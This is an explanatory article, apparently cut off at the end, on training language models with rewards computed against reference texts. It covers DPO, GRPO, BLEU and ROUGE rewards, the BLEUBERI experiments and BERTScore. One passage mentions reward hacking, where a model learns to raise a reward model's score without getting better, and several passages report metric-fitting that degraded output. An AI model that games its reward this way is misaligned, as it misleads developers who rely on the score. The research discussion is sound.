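# Scoring AI responses against reference texts in preference learning

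## What preference learning needs, and what a reference text can supply

Preference learning is a family of methods for training a language model on judgments of which response to a prompt is better. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. A shorter round of training on worked examples then teaches it to answer questions. Preference learning comes after these stages and shifts the model towards the answers people would choose. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came to wide attention with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

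Preference judgments usually come from paid annotators, a model trained on annotators' choices, or a strong language model acting as a judge. Some researchers instead score responses against a reference text, such as an example of a good answer, an encyclopaedia article, a list of rules or a book chapter. A reference text has no labels showing which response is better, so the preference has to come from the scores.

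### The training loop

Given the prompt "Why do some leaves turn red in autumn?", the model writes several responses, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A scorer, which may be a person, a formula or another model, gives each response a number or picks the better of two. An update then makes responses like the better ones more probable, and the process repeats with the next prompt. Outside information about quality enters only at the scoring step, so that is where a reference text has to supply it.

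Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only pairs of responses with a winner and a loser. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the older two-stage recipe. In that recipe developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, and then train the language model to earn high scores without straying far from where it began. For the best possible model under this recipe, the score of a response equals a constant β times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since the start, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to one prompt share that term, so it cancels when one compares them, and the separate reward model is no longer necessary. What remains is a loss for each pair, which training tries to make small:

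$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The positive number β controls how far the model may drift from that copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the logarithms are natural. Training averages the loss over all pairs.

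Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 2. The bracket is then 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, σ(0.7) is about 0.67, and the loss is about 0.40. Before training, the bracket was 0 and the loss about 0.69. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so a fall of 1 for the preferred response and 8 for the rejected one would also give 0.40. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that DPO often lowers both log-probabilities. The loss also doesn't include the margin by which the preferred response won, so the detail in finely graded scores is lost when they are converted into pairs.

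Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the numbers themselves. The model writes a group of G responses to one prompt, the scorer gives response i a reward rᵢ, and the response's advantage Aᵢ is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four responses with rewards of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30 have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of about 0.071, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes the words of the last response more probable and those of the first less probable. To restrain the model's drift from its starting point, training limits the size of each step and penalizes distance from the starting model.

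Tripling every reward, or adding a half to each, leaves the advantages unchanged. A scorer therefore does not need a meaningful scale, which helps when the score is something like a percentage of shared words. But rewards of 0.199, 0.200, 0.200 and 0.201 also give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so a difference that may be noise affects training as much as a real one. Lambert describes a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation for this kind of reason, but doing so weakens the signal from hard prompts on which only one or two responses succeed.

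Papers usually call the frozen copy the "reference model" or "reference policy" and write it π_ref. The copy has nothing to do with reference texts, but the shared word causes confusion. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses "reference models" for the language models that wrote its reference texts. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a "reference-free" judge is one that sees no reference text, while Lambert uses the term for variants of DPO without the frozen copy. Calling the copy the "starting model" avoids this ambiguity.

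### What the usual signals cost

Human labels were the first source of preference data and are still the most expensive. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30 per pair, estimated by dividing an earlier project's payments to crowdworkers by the number of samples. Labels can cost less, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project where annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

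One label per pair is often not enough, because people disagree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, required three to five independent annotators for every sample. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors labelled the same 50 comparisons for each task. They agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summary comparisons, which is not far above chance.

A reward model spreads this expense because it learns from labelled pairs once and can then score any number of new responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* needed 290,000 carefully curated pairs to train a reward model with 8 billion parameters that beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs in the whole pipeline, which would cost at most $350,000 at the project's own rates. Training then has to run the reward model, a second network, on every response. The score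 also only approximates what people want, and a model trained against it for long enough may learn to raise the score without getting better, which researchers call reward hacking.

AI judges have done the most to lower the cost of preference data. In the pipeline of Banerjee and colleagues, a synthetic pair cost about one cent for helpfulness and two for summarisation, including writing the conversation, writing two responses and taking 32 votes from a judge model. A thousand dollars bought 769 human-labelled pairs, but would buy roughly 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. Most of the benefit from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, and did not catch up on summarisation at any budget compared. A language model also graded the results, which might favour training on AI labels. However, it was a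 different model from the one that supplied the labels, and it agreed with the two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other.

At a cent a pair, AI preference labels are so cheap that saving money is a weak reason to give them up. Chang and colleagues motivate their work partly by the cost of human data and reward models, but that argument is strongest against human labels. Bias, in the sense of systematic error, seems to me the stronger reason. Lambert describes human preference data as high-noise and low-bias, and synthetic data as low-noise and high-bias. Human annotators' random errors partly cancel out over many labels. But if an AI judge consistently gives higher scores to long answers, or to answers in its own style, buying more of its labels does not help. A reference text that does not come from the judge might reduce these biases, provided that the text does not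 share them.

### Four kinds of reference text

Training against a known answer is already standard in areas such as mathematics, where a program can check whether the final number matches. Most prompts have no such check, so researchers use four kinds of text instead, which differ considerably in the information they give a scorer.

The richest reference text is a reference answer, written by a person or a model for the same prompt. For the question about leaves, it might explain that the red comes from anthocyanins, pigments that many leaves make in autumn. A scorer can compare a response with it on content, order, length, format and tone at once. But it is only one of many good answers. Chang and colleagues point out that tasks such as creative writing have no single right answer, and that one reference may not capture everything developers want from a response, such as being helpful,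 harmless and factual together. A scorer can't distinguish the features of the reference that matter from the writer's incidental choices. If the reference contains a mistake, a response that avoids the mistake loses credit.

A botany article would be a source document. A scorer can use it to catch a response that attributes the red in autumn leaves to a pigment present all summer, which is roughly true of the yellow but not of the red. The same article can be used for any number of prompts on the subject. The scorer cannot use it to check claims the article does not cover, or to judge whether a response answered the question, was a sensible length or suited a ten-year-old, so a response made of true but irrelevant sentences could pass every check.

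Unlike a reference answer, a rule or value such as "Admit it where experts disagree" applies to thousands of prompts but contains no facts about botany. The best-known method that uses such principles is Constitutional AI, from the AI company Anthropic. Lambert explains that a language model reads two responses together with written principles and picks the response that fits them better. The principles guide the choice, but the model still needs the relevant facts and has to interpret the wording in each case. The vaguer the principle, the more the preference depends on the model rather than the text. Some developers therefore write a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt, which takes more work but makes the text more like a reference answer.

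Ordinary prose is the most plentiful kind of reference text, but it is the furthest from the task because it wasn't written in response to a prompt. It does record how a person continued from a given point, so a scorer can measure whether a model's plan or reasoning makes the real continuation easier to predict. That could reward a grasp of plot, argument or style. But ordinary prose provides little evidence about whether a reply to a worried user is kind or whether a request should be refused. There is also no reason to treat the author's actual next page as better than others the author might have written.

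### Scoring against a text and copying it

Given a reference answer, one could simply train the model to reproduce it. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimises −log π(t | x), where t is the reference text. Doing so makes each successive word of t more probable.

*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT, DPO and GRPO as versions of one update that differ in the text they train on and the weight they give it. In SFT, the text comes from the dataset and the weight is always 1. In DPO and GRPO, the model writes the responses and the weight depends on how each one is judged, so the update can also make a bad response less likely. When a reference text supplies the scores, it only helps rank the model's responses and is never the training target.

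Suppose the reference reads "The red comes from anthocyanins, which the leaf makes in autumn", and the model writes "In autumn the leaf produces a new pigment, anthocyanin, and that is the red you see." SFT trains only on the reference's wording, so it gives the model's sentence no direct credit. A scorer that compares meanings can rank the sentence first, while one that counts shared words will give it partial credit, which is closer to training the model to copy. The model's freedom to use its own wording therefore depends on the scorer as well as the training method.

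Unlike SFT, scoring can only choose among responses the model already produces. If none of them mentions anthocyanin, the scorer ranks several failures, whereas SFT would train the model to produce the word. This may be why Shi and colleagues got better results from doing SFT on the reference answers before scoring than from starting with preference training. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge model compares responses with GPT-4's, SFT raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 25.0 to 53.9. A second stage of preference training raised it to 73.1 when the scorer saw the same reference answers, and to 67.5 when it did not. The references therefore accounted for 5.6 points of the second stage's gain, and most of the gain came from ranking the model's own responses.

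Scoring also does not always outperform SFT. Chang and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 5,000 prompts and reference answers. Averaged over four benchmarks, scoring did better than SFT with Qwen2.5-7B (44.6 vs. 40.0) but slightly worse with Llama-3.1-8B (32.2 vs. 33.2).

Another argument for scoring is that the model may forget less. SFT pulls the model towards text that may be far from anything it would write, while training on its own responses keeps each change close to its present behaviour. Lambert cites experiments in which loss of earlier skills correlated closely with how far a model had moved from its starting point, and in which reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT came from using the model's own responses.

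### Who wrote the reference text?

Preference judgments were originally appealing partly because comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one. Reference answers lose that advantage, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that good ones for complex, open-ended tasks can cost even more than preference judgments. The usual solution is to have a strong language model write them. Shi and colleagues obtained 60,000 reference answers from DeepSeek-V3, a leading model of its time, for about $40.

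Using a stronger model's answers as references removes the need for preference labels, but the stronger model still influences training. A scorer that favours responses resembling DeepSeek-V3's answers passes on that model's knowledge, its habits of length and layout, and its errors, much as a DeepSeek-V3 judge might have done by picking winners. Refusals can also limit which prompts are covered. When Chang and colleagues collected reference answers for one analysis, some commercial models declined certain prompts, and those prompts dropped out of the analysis.

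Human authorship does not settle the question either, because one dataset can mix answers written by people and by models. In the main training data of *BLEUBERI*, people wrote 45.2% of the reference answers in the pool, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. Selecting responses can also introduce preferences. Banerjee and colleagues follow common practice in building their SFT examples from the winning responses in preference pairs, and anyone who reused one as a reference text would be relying on the annotator who chose it.

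When the reference text is a set of rules, a factual source or a book, a stronger model is more likely to influence the training signal through the scoring. People may have written the whole list of principles, but if a frontier model judges which response follows them, its judgment still affects the signal. Shi and colleagues avoided this by having the model in training act as its own judge, so DeepSeek-V3's answers were the only outside guidance in the scoring.

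## Counting shared words: the BLEUBERI experiments

The simplest way to compare a response with a reference answer is to count the words they share. BLEU, a formula published in 2002 for evaluating machine translation, does this without a model. Chang and colleagues used BLEU as the reward for training general-purpose assistants and called the method BLEUBERI.

### How BLEU and ROUGE score a response

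BLEU splits the response into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. For each n it computes a precision pₙ, the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Matches are "clipped": an n-gram earns credit only as many times as it appears in the reference, so a response can't gain by repeating "the". The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

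$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\right),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here c is the length of the response and r is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a response could reach perfect precision with just a few words that are likely to appear in the reference.

Suppose the reference is "the treaty was signed in Paris in 1951" and the response is "the treaty was signed in Rome in 1951". Seven of the eight words match, as do five of the seven adjacent pairs, three of the six three-word sequences and two of the five four-word sequences. The two sentences are the same length, so there is no penalty, and the score is (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 2/5)^¼, or about 0.59.

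"Paris hosted the signing of the treaty in 1951" is true but scores much lower than the false sentence. Five of its nine words match the reference, since clipping excludes the second "the", and so do two of its eight pairs of adjacent words. It shares no run of three or four words with the reference, so the precisions for those lengths are zero, which makes the whole score zero. Most implementations smooth the counts to prevent this. One common form adds 1 to each match count and each total, which gives the paraphrase 0.24 and the false sentence 0.66.

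Extra references reduce the problem because BLEU accepts an n-gram that appears in any of them. It takes r from the reference closest in length to the response. A second reference that began "Paris hosted the signing" would supply the three-word and four-word matches that the paraphrase lacked.

ROUGE is a family of metrics for summaries. It mainly measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the response. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. Many papers report a version that combines recall with precision.

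### Earlier attempts to train on word overlap

Researchers had been training models on BLEU and ROUGE for a decade before BLEUBERI, with mixed results. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) tried it for two reasons in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. First, a model in ordinary training only continues human text, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any errors. Second, ordinary training improves next-word prediction, but researchers judged the finished model by BLEU or ROUGE. These metrics can't simply replace the usual loss, because they count whole words and don't change smoothly with the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for each finished sentence.

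Reinforcement learning from a random model did not converge in a reasonable time, so Ranzato and colleagues started with a conventionally trained model, applied reinforcement learning to the last few words of each sentence, and gradually extended it to the rest. Scores for translation between German and English rose from 17.74 to 20.73 on BLEU, and scores for headline writing rose from 13.01 to 16.22 on ROUGE-2. But the headline model trained on ROUGE-2 scored only 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for conventional training and 9.32 for training on BLEU. The model had therefore learned something specific to ROUGE-2 that did not carry over even to BLEU, a closely related metric.

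Human ratings often failed to rise with the scores. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), training on sentence-level BLEU raised the English–French BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating, on a scale of 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. Raters saw only 500 examples, so they could have missed a small improvement.

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) reports a clearer failure, in which training on ROUGE-L raised that metric from 35.49 to 39.08 on news summaries but cut human readability ratings from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. One summary included the passage "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the conventional model's summary of the same article. Mixing the ROUGE reward with the ordinary next-word loss raised readability to 7.04 and kept ROUGE-L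 above its starting point, at 36.90.

Other summarisation studies have had mixed results with ROUGE as a reward. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018), a ROUGE-L reward improved every automatic metric on news articles from the same two outlets. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), three people rated summaries of 20 articles. They gave significantly higher marks to the model trained with a reward learned from human ratings than to the one trained with ROUGE. Six of the ROUGE-trained model's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the other model's.

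It was also unclear whether gains in BLEU came from the BLEU reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues trained a translation model with BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, the score rose to 30.72. They argue that a model mostly samples words that are already probable, and any positive reward makes those words more probable still. The output becomes more predictable, which tends to raise BLEU regardless of the reward. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) disputes this as a general account, because in its experiments BLEU rose without the output becoming more predictable, and the choice of reward mattered. Either way, attributing a gain in BLEU to the reward requires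 a control run with an uninformative reward. Under GRPO, a constant reward would make every advantage zero, so the equivalent control is a random reward.

A reference may also stop being useful as models improve. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, found that ROUGE agreed with human labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from conventionally trained models. On summaries from a model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance. People preferred that model's summaries to the reference summaries, which probably explains much of the drop. When two responses are both better than the reference, similarity to it is a poor guide to which is better. The study also found that optimising ROUGE improved summaries for a while, but quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when optimising reward models.

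### How often BLEU agrees with people

Chang and colleagues first tested BLEU on existing human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. They removed ties and very short or long texts, sampled 900 pairs, and asked several language models to write reference answers. For 889 of the prompts, every model gave an answer.

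With five references, people had chosen the response with the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of pairs. Always picking the longer response would have matched people's choices in 65.1% of pairs, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters matched them in 76.7%. For a larger reward model, with 27 billion parameters, the paper reports 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the section on the experiment, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy. BLEU is therefore 1.4 or 3.4 points behind the larger model. With this many pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller gap could easily be chance, but the larger one suggests that BLEU is somewhat worse.

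This is still a good result for a formula that scores the false claim that the treaty was signed in Rome above a true paraphrase. One likely reason is that, in real pairs, the false response rarely copies the reference's wording while the true one avoids it. Two chatbots usually both answer in their own words, and the response with the right facts and format tends to share more words with a good reference. In one pair from the paper, the user asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The response with a labelled answer in each language and the figure of 6.1 billion scored 0.18, and the other scored 0.10. In another pair, both responses correctly called some financial advice fraudulent, but only one used the data format that the prompt required, and it scored about three times as high. Chang and colleagues chose these pairs as examples of BLEU agreeing with people,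 so the pairs don't show how often that happens.

The pairs were also fairly easy in one respect, because they came from different models and much stronger, more recent models wrote most of the references. During GRPO, the scorer ranks several responses from a single model, which are likely to differ less. The fall from 57% to 50% in OpenAI's summarisation study is a reason to expect lower agreement during GRPO, particularly once the model approaches the quality of the references.

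Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. With a single reference, agreement was over 72% when Claude-3.7-Sonnet or GPT-4o wrote it, but only 60.9% when Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, wrote it. That is worse than choosing the longer response. Using five references adds about two points at most over one good reference.

The strength of the model writing the references was not the only thing that mattered, because Gemini-2.5-Pro's references gave only 69.5% agreement with humans. They were 4.5 times as long as the responses, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across reference writers, human agreement tended to be lower when the gap in length between references and responses was larger (a correlation of −0.78). Chang and colleagues suggest that longer texts contain more unmatched n-grams, which obscure the useful signal.

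The brevity penalty is another possible explanation. When a reference is 4.5 times as long as the response, the penalty multiplies the score by e^−3.5, or about 0.03, and making the response 10% longer raises that multiplier by about 50%. When the reference is 1.6 times as long, the same 10% increase raises the multiplier by only 16%. With a very long reference, choosing the response with the higher BLEU score is therefore closer to choosing the longer response.

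Agreement also depended on the subject. Chang and colleagues sorted 18,219 Arena pairs into six domains and scored them against Claude's answers. BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing and code, and did poorly in mathematics and reasoning. In mathematics, equivalent expressions can look different, such as "x = 1/2" and "x = 0.5", and the program that split the text into words may have handled equations badly. The good result for writing is more surprising, because writing prompts allow the widest range of acceptable answers. Perhaps many of the losing responses missed the requested form or topic, which word overlap can detect.

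Putting BLEU and a reward model's score on a common scale and averaging them gave higher agreement than either score alone, so their errors differ in part.

### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues assembled 50,000 prompts with answers from Tülu 3, an open collection of training examples. Most of the prompts involved writing, where BLEU had done well. They had a base model respond to every prompt and kept the 5,000 whose responses had the lowest BLEU. They then trained with GRPO for one pass through these prompts, sampling eight responses per prompt and using BLEU to score each against the single answer in the dataset. A comparison run used the same prompts but with rewards from the 8-billion-parameter reward model.

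BLEUBERI trained three base models, which had not been through their developers' instruction training. Llama-3.1-8B could barely handle chat prompts, so it first received a round of SFT on the whole pool. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks on which GPT-4.1-mini judged the responses.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama: first round of SFT only) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
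| SFT, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

On average, training Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU achieved most of the gain from training it with the reward model. BLEU was further behind on the 3B model and slightly ahead on Llama. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B was weaker on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, than its average suggests, scoring 70.8 against 76.8 for the version trained with the reward model.

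BLEU's advantage over SFT is less secure. One pass through 5,000 prompts takes far more update steps with GRPO (1,250) than with SFT, because GRPO needs eight responses for each prompt. When Chang and colleagues gave SFT the same number of steps, it overtook BLEU on both Qwen models and fell just below it on Llama. GRPO also had to generate 40,000 responses, while SFT does not need to generate any. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no perfectly fair way to match the two methods, but these results do not show that scoring against a reference answer teaches more than copying it. Other groups have since got weaker results from BLEU rewards, as the section on RLVRR describes.

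The random-reward control is more encouraging. Other researchers had found that random rewards improved Qwen models' mathematics, but in this control Qwen2.5-7B made no meaningful gain and the 3B model got worse. BLEUBERI's improvement therefore seems to come from information in the reference answers, unlike the gain Choshen and colleagues reproduced with a constant reward.

The choice of prompts mattered a great deal when training with BLEU. With only 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 on those with the lowest initial BLEU, 40.7 on random ones, and 33.4 on the easiest, which is below its score before training. In contrast, the result of training with the reward model barely changed when that model was used to select hard prompts.

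BLEU may be useful mainly for coarse distinctions. When asked for four headlines about bio-energy, the untrained Qwen model produced an unrelated programming exercise with some Korean in it. With any sensible reference, BLEU would score that below a list of headlines. Low-BLEU prompts probably contain many such failures, whereas on easy prompts all eight responses may be adequate, in which case GRPO magnifies small differences in wording. If this is right, BLEU should become less useful as a model improves. The official instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.2, well above all the experimental versions, but Chang and colleagues did not train from it.

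A fast implementation of BLEU took 0.8 milliseconds per response, compared with 39 for the 8B reward model. At that speed, scoring the 32 responses in a BLEUBERI batch would take about 0.03 seconds, although *TensorBLEU* (2025), which moves the calculation to graphics processors, describes the computation BLEU requires as a major barrier to this kind of training. The references cost more than the scoring, but they were still inexpensive. New answers from four commercial models for all 50,000 prompts cost $352, with Gemini's free.

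### Changing the reference answers

Chang and colleagues used those extra answers to repeat the training with different references, training Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 hard prompts. The dataset's own mixture of human and model answers gave the best average score, 45.3. References from o4-mini gave 42.9, Claude-3.7-Sonnet 42.4, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 41.9, DeepSeek-V3 41.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro 34.6. Using five references together gave 44.2, and training with the reward model gave 44.1.

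Training on reference answers from stronger models did not reliably give better results. Gemini-2.5-Pro ranked first on Chatbot Arena at the time, yet training on its answers barely changed the model's performance. A small Llama model was a slightly better source of references than DeepSeek-V3. Human agreement also predicted training results poorly, with a correlation of 0.34. Chang and colleagues call this moderately strong, but with only five reference sources, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

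Length again seems the most likely explanation for Gemini's result. Its answers averaged 670 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 300 to 400 for the other commercial models, while training cut off responses at 512. The model being trained usually could not match the length of Gemini's answers, so the brevity penalty pushed it to write as much as possible. A suitable reference for BLEU is therefore about as long as the responses the developer wants, and an excellent answer that is too long may be a worse reference than a decent shorter one.

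Replacing BLEU with other scorers made less difference. A version that used a neural network to compare meanings reached 44.2 with five references. The combination that had agreed best with people, an average of BLEU and the reward model, reached 43.9. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

### Facts, fiction and human opinion

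Chang and colleagues also checked whether the trained Qwen2.5-7B models stated facts correctly. They used VeriScore, which extracts factual claims from a response and checks each against web search results. Its score combines the share of claims that the search results support with whether the response contains enough supported claims, with "enough" set at the median number for the dataset.

| Dataset | SFT | Reward model | BLEU |
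|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (questions about current facts) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (questions about history) | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

BLEU also had the highest share of supported claims on all three datasets. Its lead was largest on FreshQA, at 63.9% against 56.0% for the reward model. This makes some sense even after the treaty example. Changing Paris to Rome lowers a response's score from perfect to 0.59, so BLEU gives a true response a higher score than a similarly worded false one. A reward model has no reference to compare with and relies on what it learned in training.

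But the measurement is rough. VeriScore does not check whether a response answers the question, and the SFT model had only one pass through the data. The checker was also inconsistent. When asked the age of the world's oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, who died in 2022, and each gave a different wrong birthday. The checker still marked the BLEU-trained model's claim that Tanaka was the oldest living person as correct.

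Training with BLEU could hurt creative writing, because it rewards similarity to one answer when many different answers could be good. On the creative tasks in WildBench, one of the four benchmarks, the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7, compared with 67.2 for the version trained with the reward model and 60.4 for the SFT version. This suggests that individual responses did not get worse. But WildBench scores only one response per prompt, so it doesn't measure whether the model now writes much the same story each time.

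Training also changed the models' style, and not always towards the references. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B began 27% of its responses with "Certainly!", and the 3B version 52%, although fewer than 1% of the reference answers began that way. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency from Qwen's pretraining. The models trained with the reward model similarly tended to open with "Sure!". Formatting such as headings and bold type appeared in 91% of responses from the Qwen2.5-7B trained with the reward model, compared with 71% for the BLEU version and 48% for the SFT version.

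For the human evaluation, two annotators compared 120 pairs of responses from two Qwen2.5-7B models, one trained with BLEU and the other with the reward model. They did not know which model wrote which response, and the researchers had removed openings such as "Certainly!". One annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the other model's response in 47.5% of pairs and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained model's. In the 63 pairs where both annotators chose a winner, their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, although they had not set up the task or seen the outputs before. The comparison makes a large loss of quality unlikely, and nothing like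 the broken summaries of 2017 appeared.

Chang and colleagues credit stronger base models, better references and better training algorithms for avoiding the earlier failures. The short training may have helped too. Optimising ROUGE also improved OpenAI's summaries at first but later made them worse, and training for 1,250 steps may have ended before a similar decline. Chang and colleagues list training time among the things they did not explore.

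### Does a gain on one overlap metric carry over to others?

*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues, 2025) applied the same combination of GRPO and BLEU to IBM models that take speech as input and answer in text. On questions about audiobook recordings, BLEU training raised a 2-billion-parameter model's BLEU score from 27.74 to 44.90, compared with 40.88 for SFT. Without GRPO's penalty for drift, training diverged, especially on larger datasets. The penalty serves much the same purpose as the next-word loss that had fixed the unreadable news summaries.

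They then trained the same model on other overlap metrics, including METEOR, which also gives credit for related forms of a word. Each reward produced the best result on its own metric, usually at the expense of others:

| Reward | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 44.90 | 53.35 | 64.88 | 68.48 |
| ROUGE-2 | 37.82 | 54.15 | 65.27 | 58.87 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.95 | 53.84 | 65.44 | 59.27 |
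| METEOR | 37.69 | 51.74 | 62.63 | 70.25 |

Switching the reward from BLEU to ROUGE-2 raised the ROUGE-2 score by 0.8 points but lowered BLEU by 7 and METEOR by nearly 10. Training on any reward other than BLEU left the BLEU score below that of SFT. Ranzato and colleagues found the same pattern with headlines ten years earlier, which suggests that part of each gain comes from fitting the metric. Training on BLEU gave the highest average over all the metrics in the study. However, Elmakies and colleagues did not collect human ratings, and a language model had written the reference answers for the audiobook questions. The scores therefore measure how closely the trained model reproduced those reference answers, not whether listeners would have found its own answers more useful.

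## Comparing meaning with embeddings: RefAlign

Word-counting metrics such as BLEU treat "imported" and "foreign" as different words. A neural network can represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for words people use in similar ways. A metric that compares embeddings can therefore score a paraphrase higher than word counting would. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a metric based on this idea, and RefAlign, a training method from 2025, uses that metric as its reward.

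### How BERTScore compares two texts

BERTScore takes its embeddings from BERT or a similar network, which reads the whole text before producing a vector for each token. The vector for "bank" therefore differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The metric computes the cosine similarity between every token in the response and every token in the reference, which is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. It then matches each token to its most similar counterpart in the other text. Averaging these best matches over the reference's tokens gives recall (R), and averaging over the response's tokens gives precision (P):

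$$R=\frac{1}{|t|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\cos(\mathbf{y}_i,\mathbf{t}_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(\mathbf{y}_i,\mathbf{t}_j),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here y is the response, t is the reference, and |y| and |t| are their lengths in tokens. Users can also give rare words more weight, or rescale the result so that unrelated sentences score about 0.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad", which shares two words with the reference, higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars", which shares one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the similarities are 0.7 for "consumers" and "people", 0.8 for "prefer" and "like", 0.8 for "imported" and "foreign", and 0.95 for "cars" in both sentences. The paraphrase's precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.81. In the other sentence, "people"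 and "like" might match at 0.95 and 0.9, but the best match for "foreign" is "abroad" at 0.6, and the best match for "cars" is "places" at 0.4. Recall is then 0.71. If "visiting" also matches at 0.4, precision is 0.65 and F1 is 0.68, which is lower than the paraphrase's F1.

BERTScore also matched human judgments better than BLEU did. On individual German-to-English translations, its rank correlation with those judgments was 0.55, against 0.42 for BLEU.

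### False statements that score well

Averaging similarity across words helps paraphrases score well, but it also means that small errors barely lower the score. The earlier false response replaced "Paris" with "Rome" in the reference "the treaty was signed in Paris in 1951". If identical words have a similarity of 0.98 and the two cities have a similarity of 0.8, the response's F1 is about 0.96. Its BLEU score was 0.59, because one wrong word prevents every longer n-gram containing it from matching.

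Inserting "not" before "signed" may lower recall even less. Recall measures how well the response matches each word of the reference, and the response still contains all of those words. The extra "not" can lower recall only by changing the vectors of the words around it.

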